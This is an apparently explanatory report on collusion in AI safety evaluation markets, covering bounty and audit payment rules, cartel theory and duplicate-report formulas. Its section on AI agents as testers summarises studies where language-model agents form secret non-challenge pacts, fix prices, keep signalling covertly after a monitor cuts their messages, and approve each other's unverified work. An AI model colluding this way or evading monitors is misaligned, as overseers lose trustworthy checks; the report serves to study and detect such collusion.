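# Detecting collusion among paid participants in AI safety evaluation markets

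## Who is paid to test AI systems, and how

AI developers and testing platforms pay outsiders to find faults in AI systems, and some governments now press developers to let an outside firm examine their safety claims. An *evaluation market* is any arrangement in which outsiders earn money for finding, judging or certifying faults in an AI system. Buyers pay for the testers' independence as much as for their skill. When people test the same model independently, one may catch what another misses, and if two report the same weakness, the buyer can be fairly confident that it is real.

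A *ring* is a group of nominal competitors who collude to raise their joint pay. Its members might submit one discovery under several names, resubmit an old fault in new words, approve each other's work, or agree to leave something out. The buyer then pays several times for one piece of work or, worse, gets a clean report on a system with a serious fault. Governments have long fought rings among building contractors and other suppliers, and economists have developed statistical tests, auction rules and leniency schemes against them. How well those tools work in an evaluation market depends on who does each job and what they must do to get paid.

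### The roles

*Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a policy brief by Rehse, Valet and Walter published by the German economic research institute ZEW in April 2024, treats testing as a way of producing information. The buyer wants to know how hard it is to make a model misbehave in a particular setting, and can approximate this by the money or skill it takes. The proposed design has four roles. The *developer* supplies the model and commissions an *organiser*, who recruits the other participants and gives them access to the model. *Red-teamers* try to make the model misbehave and report how they did it; each reported fault, with the evidence needed to reproduce it, is a *finding*. *Validators* check that each finding falls within the agreed setting and that the output is unwanted, and assess how severe it is.

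Validators have to use judgement, because whether an output is a fault depends on its context. A made-up event is fine in a short story but is a fault in an answer about political news. For a medical system, the validator should be a physician or a medical scientist. The validator's discretion is useful to an honest organiser, but it also allows a dishonest validator to take payment for a favourable decision.

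Rehse and colleagues wanted separate roles because developers had often asked red-teamers in internal exercises to grade their own success. They also wanted all other participants to be independent of the developer, but they paid much less attention to ties among those participants. The brief has no provision for a red-teamer and a validator who are friends, or for one person posing as ten red-teamers, and collusion among participants depends on such ties.

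A fifth role is the *auditor*, a firm or institute hired to examine a developer's system or safety claims and report on them. An auditor is supposed to assess the whole of what it examines, while a red-teamer can report a single fault and leave. Auditors often have access to documents and staff that bounty hunters do not.

### Five ways of paying

A *flat fee* does not depend on what the tester finds. OpenAI paid invited experts a salary to look for bad behaviour in GPT-4 before its release, according to Rethink Priorities' 2023 study *AI Safety Bounties*. A salaried tester earns no more by copying a colleague's finding or splitting one finding into several. But the salary also gives testers no reason to search hard, and a tester who hopes to be invited back has some reason to go easy on the company that hired them.

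A *first-reporter bounty* pays only the first person to report a fault. This is the customary rule in software security, where companies have for years paid outsiders to report bugs, and AI developers have adopted the bounty format. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It covers, among other things, attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI's own teams sort the reports, so the company develops the systems, runs the bounty and validates the findings.

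Google runs a comparable programme and publishes its rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a top reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini or Search. A similar attack on a second-tier product earns up to $15,000, as does stealing sensitive data from a product in either tier. Before launching the programme, Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for faults in its AI products.

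Neither OpenAI's announcement nor SecurityWeek's account of Google's launch includes a rule for *duplicates*, which are reports of a fault that someone else, or the same person under another name, has also reported. OpenAI's announcement also omits payment amounts. If the two companies follow the usual practice in software, the second report earns nothing, so knowing what others are about to submit is valuable.

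Both programmes also exclude much of what people usually mean by AI safety. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and Google excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. OpenAI covers some of this in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join, such as those on biological-risk content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The public bounties therefore closely resemble ordinary software bounties, and evidence about cheating in software bounties applies to them fairly directly. It is less clear how well that evidence applies to the private campaigns, because a selected group is easier to vet than the general public but its members are also more likely to know one another.

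In a *shared pot*, the organiser divides a fixed prize fund among everyone with valid findings. This format is familiar from contests for auditing blockchain software rather than from AI evaluation. The buyer knows the total cost before the contest starts, but each tester's income depends on how many findings the others submit. Under some formulas for dividing the fund, a group can earn more by reporting one fault under several names.

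Rehse and colleagues recommend weighting red-teamers' pay by novelty. They write the reward as *g*(harm, novelty), a function whose exact shape they leave open but which rises with both the damage a fault could do and its difference from what others have found. A language model accepts practically any string of text, so there is an enormous range of inputs to test. If heavily tested areas pay badly, testers will spread out across that range without anyone having to assign them areas. ZEW researchers have also tested such rules in experiments.

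In 2022 OpenAI ran a contest asking the public for feedback on problematic ChatGPT outputs. A third of the judging weight went to feedback that was novel or otherwise improved the company's understanding of the system. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded twenty prizes of $500 in credits. A Rethink Priorities study reported that one researcher felt none of the entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, although they did supply more examples of known problems. The researcher mostly blamed mistakes in the contest's set-up. OpenAI had not published the entries at the time of the study, so outsiders could not check how many were near-copies of one another.

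The last rule, *pay for agreement*, applies to validators. The organiser often has no answer key, so it compares verdicts with each other and pays the validators whose verdicts match the rest. Organisers of crowdsourced data labelling have used versions of this. The truth is the obvious answer to agree on when validators cannot talk to each other, but if they can, they may agree to approve everything unread and still be paid in full. Rehse and colleagues hold that validators need their own incentive scheme, but propose no formula for one.

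Real programmes combine these rules. Astroware's *6,000 Hours of Red-Teaming* (2026) describes 32 challenges run over ten weeks with 392 participants. Each challenge targeted one kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery or self-preservation under pressure. Participants wrote test scenarios, reviewers scored them for specificity, realism and research value, and pay depended on the scores. Participants then attacked each other's scenarios, and software later checked for duplicates in wording and meaning. Astroware discarded roughly 40% of the candidate scenarios and offered the remaining 200 to Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits, which had shipped with 111 scenarios.

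By that count, the network produced about one surviving scenario for every two participants, at about 30 hours of work apiece. Two features of the design matter for collusion. Red-teamers also served as validators, reviewing their rivals' work. Astroware says the 392 participants were independent and the money went to genuine contributions, but it doesn't give the pay rates or describe any check that the 392 accounts belonged to 392 people.

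### Auditors at the end of 2026

Auditing is growing quickly, largely under political pressure. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which auditors must finish any work, so a company can meet the hiring deadline just by signing a contract.

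State law goes further in Illinois. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 summary by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, describes new measures in Illinois, California and Virginia. Of the three, only Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, with rules on access and publication. California passed two laws. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for independent verifiers, and the state is to certify the verifiers by 2028, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Under AB 1405, the state will keep a register of AI auditors, and only registered auditors may sell or perform an AI audit. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of licensing.

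Developers' own arrangements go further than the law requires. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine.

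In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry that followed. Two METR staff and one contractor from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The inquiry used $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models, and Stan reports that OpenAI paid for the credits. Three people's wages for six days would normally be a small fraction of that sum.

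METR could probably have paid the bill itself, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. A small consultancy would have had to turn the job down or accept the developer's credits. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use significant quantities of free tokens. People disagree about whether developers should pay auditors' costs at all. Rehse and colleagues think they should, as companies do for financial audits.

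AI testing is shorter of people than of money. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko spoke to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around thirty AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. There is no accepted standard yet for a rigorous audit, so a buyer cannot easily tell a thorough auditor from a cheap one. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* reports an evaluator's complaint that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the assessments that companies and governments request.

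The same few evaluators appear repeatedly. During 2026, METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, evaluated new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and tested both companies' systems for monitoring their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's. METR also lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners. This is not an accusation against anyone in the market, but suppliers often find it easier to coordinate when there are few of them and they meet.

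### How a procurement cartel works

Most of the theory of rings comes from procurement, where governments and firms buy by inviting bids. Suppose a city asks for sealed bids to resurface a road, and four local contractors could each do the work for $1 million, including a normal profit. If they compete, the winning bid will be close to that. But they could instead agree beforehand that one of them will win at $1.3 million. The other three can then submit *cover bids*, which are deliberately losing offers of $1.35 million or more, to make the tender look competitive, or they can *withhold bids*. The four can *take turns* winning if more roads are coming up. Otherwise, the winner can compensate the losers with a *side payment* of money or favours outside the tender's rules, perhaps disguised as a subcontract.

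The ring has gained $300,000, or $75,000 for each member if they share equally. A member who breaks the deal and bids $1.29 million gains $290,000 at once, but the others presumably never cooperate again. Staying loyal therefore pays better only if the member expects the ring to last for at least four contracts, including this one, because four shares come to $300,000. This makes rings easier to sustain among bidders who meet regularly than among those who meet only once. The temptation to cheat never quite goes away, and leniency schemes exploit it by offering a lighter penalty to the first member who confesses.

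A *screen* is a statistical test that flags behaviour worth investigating, using records that the buyer usually already has. Contractors who work out their prices separately tend to arrive at different figures, so a screen might flag losing bids that sit just above the winning one in tender after tender. It might also flag four firms that win in strict rotation. Neither pattern proves an agreement, and proof has to come from messages, payments or testimony. Paving firms may have nearly identical costs because they buy asphalt from the same plant, and a firm may decline to bid because its order book is full.

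Many evaluation markets have no bids to screen. Google, for example, sets its own rewards, so red-teamers acting together could not raise the $20,000 maximum. They could still decide which faults to report, when, and under whose name, and if validators belonged to the ring, they could also decide the verdicts. Any evidence of a ring would then be in the submission records. Audit contracts are more like the road example, because a developer that asks several firms for quotes could receive cover bids.

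The public record contains few proven cases of collusion in AI evaluation. This is weak evidence that participants are honest, because these markets are young and organisers hold much of the relevant data. Collusion rings are better documented in procurement and inspection. The closest comparisons to AI evaluation are software bounties and audit contests, where strangers have competed for rewards for longer.

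## What counts as collusion among paid testers

Testers who work together do not always cheat the buyer, so an organiser needs a way to tell a ring from a team. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that collusion has no universal definition, but that the word generally means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense. An organiser can seldom observe secrecy. It is more practical to ask whether three conditions hold:

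1. The participants are nominal competitors: the organiser pays them separately and relies on them to work independently.
2. They coordinate, so that what each one does depends on what the others do or have promised to do.
3. They gain at the expense of the organiser or of the truth of the report.

The first condition covers a red-teamer and a validator as well as two red-teamers. A red-teamer and a validator don't compete for the same reward, but the validator's approval means little if the two have a deal. The third condition includes the truth of the report because the organiser is not always the victim. If a developer and its auditor agree to soften a finding, the developer gets what it wanted, and this harms the people who later rely on the report.

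Coordination alone is often harmless. Under the novelty-weighted pay described earlier, each tester's choices depend on where the others have searched, and the buyer gains from that.

### Teams, false names and coincidences

Code4rena runs contests for auditing blockchain software. Its *Judging criteria* list encouraging teams as one goal of the judging system, along with rewarding unique findings and resisting Sybil accounts, which are several accounts that one person secretly runs. Contestants who report the same fault share the award, but the platform counts a team's reports of that fault as one, so a team gains nothing by filing it four times. Four people who secretly share notes and file separately may do the same work as a team, but they mislead the organiser about how many independent searches it has paid for, and they may collect several shares of the award.

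Declared teams still have a drawback. If the five strongest contestants all join one team, the buyer gets one search from them instead of five.

This report counts one person running ten accounts as collusion, because the first condition concerns the accounts the organiser pays, not the number of people behind them. Competition law would not, since nobody can conspire alone under it. But the organiser believes it is paying ten competitors, and ten accounts can do almost anything that a ring of ten people can. This form of collusion is also unusually stable, because there is no partner who might cheat or confess.

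Code4rena's *Code of Conduct* bans alternate accounts, and staff can suspend or remove offenders and take back their awards. The ban applies even to someone who files different, honest findings under two names and may have taken nothing from anyone. A flat ban makes sense because an organiser can prove that a second account exists more easily than what the account gained.

Copying without consent looks like collusion to a judge. If a contestant obtains a rival's draft and submits it without the rival's agreement, that is theft, but the judge sees two nearly identical reports either way. Code4rena tells contestants to keep all submissions confidential until the audit report is public, and its judges reject every report that appears to be a direct copy of another. Colluders therefore gain nothing from copied reports, even if no one can prove they had an agreement. However, a victim of theft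 also loses the award, and a spiteful contestant could presumably use the rule to get a rival's finding rejected.

Independent testers also report the same fault by coincidence, which does the buyer no harm. Code4rena treats reports as duplicates if a reasonable fix to one underlying cause would stop all the reported exploits from working. Judges can apply that test without knowing whether the testers communicated.

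Coincidental matches are much more common when testers share a library of known attacks. If fifty red-teamers run the same public collection of jailbreak prompts against a new model, many of them will file the same findings within hours. They have not coordinated, because each chose the library alone, but the buyer has received far fewer than fifty independent searches. Code4rena deals with part of this problem by generally ruling out faults from earlier audit reports listed for the contest, though a judge can still accept an old fault that the buyer should already have fixed. Testers are coordinating if the library is private and they rely on it to decide who will file what.

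### Does collusion need an agreement?

In American competition law, collusion requires an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal statute against price-fixing, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts read all three terms as requiring one. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Rivals who merely behave alike have engaged in *parallel conduct*, which is not enough to break the law. For example, two petrol stations on the same corner can match each other's prices by watching each other's signs, without communicating.

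Direct evidence of an agreement is rare, so courts let plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence. Plaintiffs who do so must show parallel conduct and "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely. The Third Circuit lists a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy, and it allows for others. If a bounty pays only the first person to report a fault, a red-teamer with a $20,000 finding has a strong reason to file it at once, so waiting looks like conduct against self-interest. If access logs show that three red-teamers found the same fault, waited a month and then filed on the same day, each risked losing the payment, which makes little sense unless they trusted the others to wait.

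Leslie (2025) argues in *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox* that courts discount circumstantial evidence in the markets where price-fixing is easiest. When there are only a few sellers, each can watch the others closely, and a judge may attribute suspicious behaviour to that rather than to an agreement. An organiser would have the same difficulty telling the two apart among the small group of firms that audit leading AI developers.

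Two rulings on hotel software help to show whether the shared library counts as collusion. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over Las Vegas Strip hotels' use of Cendyn's software, which recommends room rates. The hotels had adopted the software over a decade and could reject its recommendations. The plaintiffs did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

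In July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed a similar lawsuit against casino-hotels in Atlantic City to go ahead. The plaintiffs alleged that each hotel supplied private data on prices and occupancy, knowing that its competitors would benefit, and that the hotels accepted the recommended rate 90% of the time. They also alleged that room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell at nearly all the hotels. Competing casinos would be unlikely to raise rates while occupancy fell, because they make much of their money from guests who gamble.

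Nobody has yet proved these allegations. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, an early hurdle in a lawsuit. The Third and Ninth Circuits also disagree less than it might seem. The Ninth Circuit did not address the claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, because the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped it, according to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*.

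Red-teamers who each download a public attack library resemble the Las Vegas hotels. They resemble the Atlantic City hotels if they instead upload their unpublished findings to a shared tool that recommends what each of them should file and when. This holds even when they never contact each other and can ignore the advice.

An organiser, though, can write broader rules than a court applies. The UK competition regulator, the CMA, has a comparable power. The ordinary ban in British law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", but CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) explains that the regulator may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without establishing whether the firms had an understanding. An organiser should want good evidence of an agreement before it accuses someone of joining a ring, but it needs much less evidence to change a payment rule, because the change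 doesn't accuse anyone of cheating.

### When a ring holds together

No court will enforce a ring's agreement, so the ring lasts only while each member expects to do better by staying loyal. Let *C* be a member's pay per contest inside the ring, *N* the pay under ordinary competition, and *D* the pay from one betrayal. The *discount factor*, δ, measures how much the next contest counts relative to this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is low if the member is impatient or doubts there will be a next contest.

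Suppose that one betrayal ends the ring for good. A loyal member earns *C* every time, which is worth *C*/(1 − δ) in total. A traitor earns *D* once and *N* in every later contest, which is worth *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ). Loyalty pays at least as well as betrayal if

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

With *D* = 45, *C* = 30 and *N* = 20, the threshold is 15/25, or 0.6. At that value, loyalty and betrayal are both worth 75. At 0.5, loyalty is worth 60 and betrayal 65, so the ring breaks up. If members discount the future only because the ring might not meet again, 0.6 means a 60% chance of another contest after each one, or 2.5 contests on average. For the road contractors described earlier, the threshold is about 0.74.

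The threshold moves with the design of the programme, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | *D* | *C* | *N* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 45 | 30 | 20 | 0.60 |
| A traitor can also file partners' findings | 60 | 30 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Honest competition pays badly | 45 | 30 | 10 | 0.43 |
| More members share the ring's income | 45 | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| One member finds an exceptionally valuable fault | 200 | 30 | 20 | 0.94 |

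A first-reporter rule tends to raise *D* because ring members have to tell each other what they have found, and a member who files a partner's finding first takes the whole reward. A crowded bounty tends to lower *D*, because if most honest reports are duplicates and earn nothing, members have little to lose by staying in the ring. Rewards in a bounty are also very uneven, so a ring could survive months of small findings and then break up over a large one.

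The formula assumes that members notice a betrayal immediately. If a traitor can cheat in two contests before the others find out, the threshold in the starting example rises from 0.6 to its square root, about 0.77. An organiser can therefore weaken rings by delaying news of who filed what, whereas an up-to-date public leaderboard helps members check on each other. The Third Circuit similarly noted, when discussing hotels, that real-time price monitoring helps cartels police their members. But delay also prevents honest participants from checking the organiser's decisions.

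In a single contest, unlike a standing bounty, members of a ring have no future collusion to lose by breaking their agreement. The theory therefore predicts that they will break it, unless they also meet in other contests or care about staying friends.

### AI agents as paid testers

Some red-teamers and validators are AI agents, and the legal distinction between agreement and parallel conduct is hard to apply to them. Hammond and colleagues point out that it is hard to attribute intent to a simple algorithm, and that AI agents may communicate in ways very different from human conversation. Agents can also act alike because of a common cause. For example, ten copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to report similar faults without any contact.

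When agents can talk, they often make explicit agreements. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 31 games of *Liar's Bar*, a bluffing game in which players can challenge one another. Two agents with a private channel exchanged 1,869 messages in these games, and 73.7% contained an explicit pact not to challenge the partner's plays, which a court would easily find to be an agreement.

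*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes simulated auctions in which agents could chat and were told only to maximise profit. The agents set minimum prices and took turns to win. Another language model scored the logs for illegality out of 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, but these rates depend heavily on the scoring model's judgement.

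*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared ten market sessions in which sellers could message each other once a round with ten in which they could not. In each session, five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. A separate model then scored how strongly the sellers' reasoning showed an attempt to coordinate.

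Sellers who could send messages tried to coordinate significantly more often, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and drew closer together. The effect on trades was much less clear. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and total profit was lower with messages, at $451 against $613, but the uncertainty ranges overlap in both comparisons. Agrawal and colleagues found in several of their experiments that sellers who colluded more often earned less. These sellers tried to collude, but *C* was probably no higher than *N*, which would mean they did not make the gain that the third condition requires.

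The researchers then put the sellers under two kinds of pressure. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26. Without the executive's threat, a monitor that read the sellers' messages and threatened their licences brought the price down to $86.24. After the monitor caught them, sellers could send only five characters at a time, and some kept signalling with a tilde or an arrow. With both kinds of pressure the price was $96.16, so adding the monitor to the executive's threat made almost no difference. Agrawal and colleagues accept that the threat may have made each seller hold out for a high price independently, which would be parallel conduct. The experiment also used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

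*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) studies a task closer to what a validator does. Pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy and a reward that usually favoured approval. A pair counted as colluding if both agents approved anyway. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 such pairs, 15 from each of three models, and resumed them under changed conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs.

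After learning that the rewards had stopped, pairs still approved each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model. Pairs that had never received a reward never did. A penalty without an explanation had no significant effect. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh one and stopped the reward, the newcomer never approved unverified work, but the agent that stayed did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. When the reward continued after the replacement, collusion usually returned, even if the newcomer was a different model.

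Under the formula above, a ring has no reason to continue colluding once the money stops. These agents mostly did continue, which Cahyono attributes to their memory of earlier rounds. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair, though organisers cannot do this to people. Making the rule possible to follow also ended the collusion.

Only nine of the 45 pairs began with an explicit agreement; the other 36 began when an agent privately relaxed the rule. In the two models that produced both kinds of pair, the two kinds persisted almost equally after the rewards stopped. An organiser who looked only for explicit agreements would have missed four-fifths of the colluding pairs.

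This was arguably not collusion of a kind that should worry an organiser. The agents faced a rule they could not follow, and banning them would have left that rule in place. Most of the work they approved was probably sound, and when they could send full evidence, they accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Cahyono considers the behaviour a reasonable adaptation at first and a problem only because it persisted.

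However, the organiser asked for verified work and received approvals without the required evidence, and that loss is the same whether or not the agents made a deal. Buyers in real markets can also lose when no one has shown that sellers had an agreement. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp argues in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that it should make no legal difference that algorithms are tools and not market participants. Mondaq's legal commentary *Collusion by Code* warns that companies and individuals can still be criminally liable when they use autonomous pricing agents.

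The objection about the lost checks is stronger when an organiser is deciding how far to trust a set of reports. Agents that have learned to approve each other's work are not independent, so the organiser can discount their verdicts without proving an agreement. Punishment is different because it falls on the operator, the person or company that entered the agents. An operator whose agents drift into a bad habit may only have failed to notice, but one who reads the agents' promises not to challenge each other and leaves them running has knowingly joined the scheme.

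## Splitting rewards through duplicate reports

Honest testers sometimes find the same fault, and the organiser has to decide what to pay each of them. If a duplicate earns nothing, the second tester has worked for free. If it earns something, anyone who finds a fault has a reason to report it again under another name, or to ask a friend to report it. Organisers of contests for auditing *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, have faced this problem since 2021 and publish their payment formulas. Most of the evidence here comes from those contests, which pay from a shared pot. It shows what cheating would earn rather than how often people cheat.

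### How the pot is divided

The simplest rule divides the reward for each fault equally among the reports of it. Two contestants who report the same fault each get half. But if one of them reports it twice, there are three reports, and that contestant gets two thirds.

Audit contests therefore shrink the reward as well as dividing it. Code4rena's *Awarding* sets out a rule that several rivals also use, with different numbers. When there are *n* reports of a fault, each report earns

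*w* × *a*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*

points. The weight *w* depends on severity, and *a* is a number below 1 that sets how fast the reward shrinks. With *a* = 0.85, a fault with a weight of 1 is worth 1 point in total if one person reports it, 0.85 if two do and 0.72 if three do. After the contest, the organiser adds up everyone's points and divides the pot in proportion.

Code4rena's formula used 0.85, with a weight of 10 for a high-severity fault and 3 for a medium one. The older examples in Code4rena's *Historical info* fit 0.9. The platform announced on 13 May 2026 that it would shut down, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown*, but other platforms still use its formula. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* and CodeHawks' *Payouts* both give 0.9, with weights of 5 for high severity and 1 for medium.

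One page of Cantina's documentation gives a formula for duplicate reports that doesn't match its examples. The formula divides the full points by 1 + 0.8(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of reports, but the examples, 4.5 points each for two reports and 2.7 each for three, fit a multiplier of 0.9ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. Someone who filed a unique finding twice instead of once would earn 11% more points in total under the printed formula, but 10% fewer under the one that fits the examples.

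Sherlock tells contestants that its formula penalises anyone who reports a finding under several identities. HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* promises that extra accounts will not bring in more money. Both statements are true when nobody else has found the fault, but often false when someone else has.

### When a second report pays

Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, worked out when cheating pays. The author writes under a pseudonym, and the audit firm yAudit published the analysis. Suppose one person files *k* reports of a fault that *m* other people have also reported, once each. There are *m* + *k* reports in total, so leaving out the severity weight, this person earns *k* × *a*ᵐ⁺ᵏ⁻¹/(*m* + *k*). A single honest report would have earned *a*ᵐ/(*m* + 1). Filing *k* times gives more points if

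*k*(*m* + 1)*a*ᵏ⁻¹ > *m* + *k*.

If nobody else has found the fault, *m* is 0 and the condition becomes *a*ᵏ⁻¹ > 1, which is impossible when *a* is below 1. Duplicating a unique finding therefore never gains points. With even one other finder the answer can change, as these totals for *a* = 0.85 show:

| Other finders | One report | Two reports | Three reports | Four reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
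| 0 | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.614 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.482 | 0.461 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 0.241 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.148 | 0.162 | 0.160 |

The cheat gains because the duplicate reduces the other finders' share of the points. With one other finder, a second report shrinks the fault's total from 0.85 points to 0.72 but raises the cheat's share from a half to two thirds. The honest finder drops from 0.425 points to 0.241. Drastic Watermelon gives a milder example at *a* = 0.9, in which one of four finders files twice and the other three each lose 28% of their points for that fault.

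If both finders cheat by filing twice, each has two of the four reports and earns 0.307 points, less than the 0.425 each would have earned if both had been honest. But a finder who expects the other to file twice still does better by filing twice, because a single report would earn only 0.241. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off.

A contestant usually has to guess whether anyone else will report the same fault. Suppose either nobody else will or exactly one other person will. When *a* is 0.85, filing twice loses 0.150 points if nobody else reports the fault and gains 0.057 if someone does, so it gains points on average only if the contestant is at least 73% sure that someone else will report it. When *a* is 0.9, the loss is 0.100 and the gain is 0.090, so 53% is enough. Code4rena's small change to *a*, from 0.9 to 0.85, therefore made filing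 twice a considerably worse gamble. It also cut the largest possible gain on a fault of weight 1 from 0.124 points to 0.072.

But contestants can now be more confident that someone else will report the same fault. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) examined about three years of Code4rena reports. The number of credited contestants per contest almost doubled, while the smallest group that could have found all the significant faults stayed the same size. The extra contestants mostly found faults that others also found.

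AI agents probably add to the overlap. Immunefi's *Audit Competitions* says dozens of autonomous AI systems now compete alongside people on its platform. zkSecurity, a security research firm, says bug bounties are filling up with valuable findings, duplicates and worthless AI-written reports.

### How fast the reward has to shrink

Setting *a* at 0.5 or less ensures that filing duplicates never earns someone more points, however many reports they file and however many other finders there are. Someone who files two reports instead of one gains points unless the extra report at least halves what each report earns. Under the contest formula, going from *n* reports to *n* + 1 multiplies the pay per report by *a* × *n*/(*n* + 1). This factor is always below *a* but approaches it as *n* grows, so *a* must be no more than 0.5 to guarantee the halving in every case. Filing three or more reports doesn't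 help either, because the pay per report then falls at least as fast as the number of reports rises.

*Argus* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem in a system that pays people to report pirated films and software. It describes earlier schemes that paid each of *n* informers *c* × 2⁻ⁿ⁺¹, where *c* is a fixed sum, so each extra report halved everyone's pay. If all reporters of a fault earn the same, this is the slowest decline in pay under which nobody gains by filing a duplicate.

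This protection also reduces honest testers' rewards. If five people independently find a fault of weight 1, each earns 0.104 points at *a* = 0.85 but only 0.0125 at *a* = 0.5. A tester who expects many rivals might then skip obvious faults, which is a problem if those faults are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this reduction by paying earlier informers more and guaranteeing each informer a minimum. Rewards then depend on the order in which reports arrive, unlike in most audit contests.

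Other formulas give quite different protection. AgentArena's *Reward Distribution* describes a pot for AI agents that audit code. A high-severity fault starts with a weight of 16, loses 1 for each duplicate, down to a minimum of 4, and is then split equally among the agents that found it. If one other agent has found the same fault, a cheat who files a second report raises their total from 7.5 points to 9.33. If no other agent has found it, the cheat loses only 1 of 16 points by filing a duplicate.

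HackenProof states the usual 0.9 formula, but its worked example divides by the number of reporters twice. If HackenProof pays according to the example, a second report lowers a finder's total points when there is one other finder and raises them by about 1% when there are two others.

The table compares these rules for a tester who files twice instead of once. The last column assumes, as before, that at most one other person will report the fault.

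| Rule | Change in points, unique finding | Change in points, one other finder | How sure of company the cheat must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no shrinking | 0% | +33% | Any chance will do |
| 16 minus 1 per duplicate, then split | −6% | +24% | 35% |
| *a* = 0.9 | −10% | +20% | 53% |
| *a* = 0.85 | −15% | +13% | 73% |
| *a* = 0.9, divided by *n* twice | −55% | −20% | Never pays |
| *a* = 0.5 | −50% | −33% | Never pays |

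The AI-agent pot is the second easiest of the six to exploit. An operator may also be able to add competitors most cheaply there, by running another copy of the same agent.

### From points to money

A contestant who loses points can still gain money. The pot is fixed, so when a duplicate report reduces the total points awarded for one finding, every other point in the contest is worth more.

Suppose *a* = 0.5, the fault has a weight of 1, and one other participant finds the fault. One honest report earns 0.25 points, while two reports from the same person earn 0.167 points combined. If the contest's other findings are worth 5 points in total, someone who holds 4 of those points would receive 4.25/5.5 of the pot (77.3%) by reporting the fault once and 4.167/5.25 (79.4%) by reporting it twice. Someone who holds only 1 of the 5 points would fall from 22.7% to 22.2% by reporting it twice.

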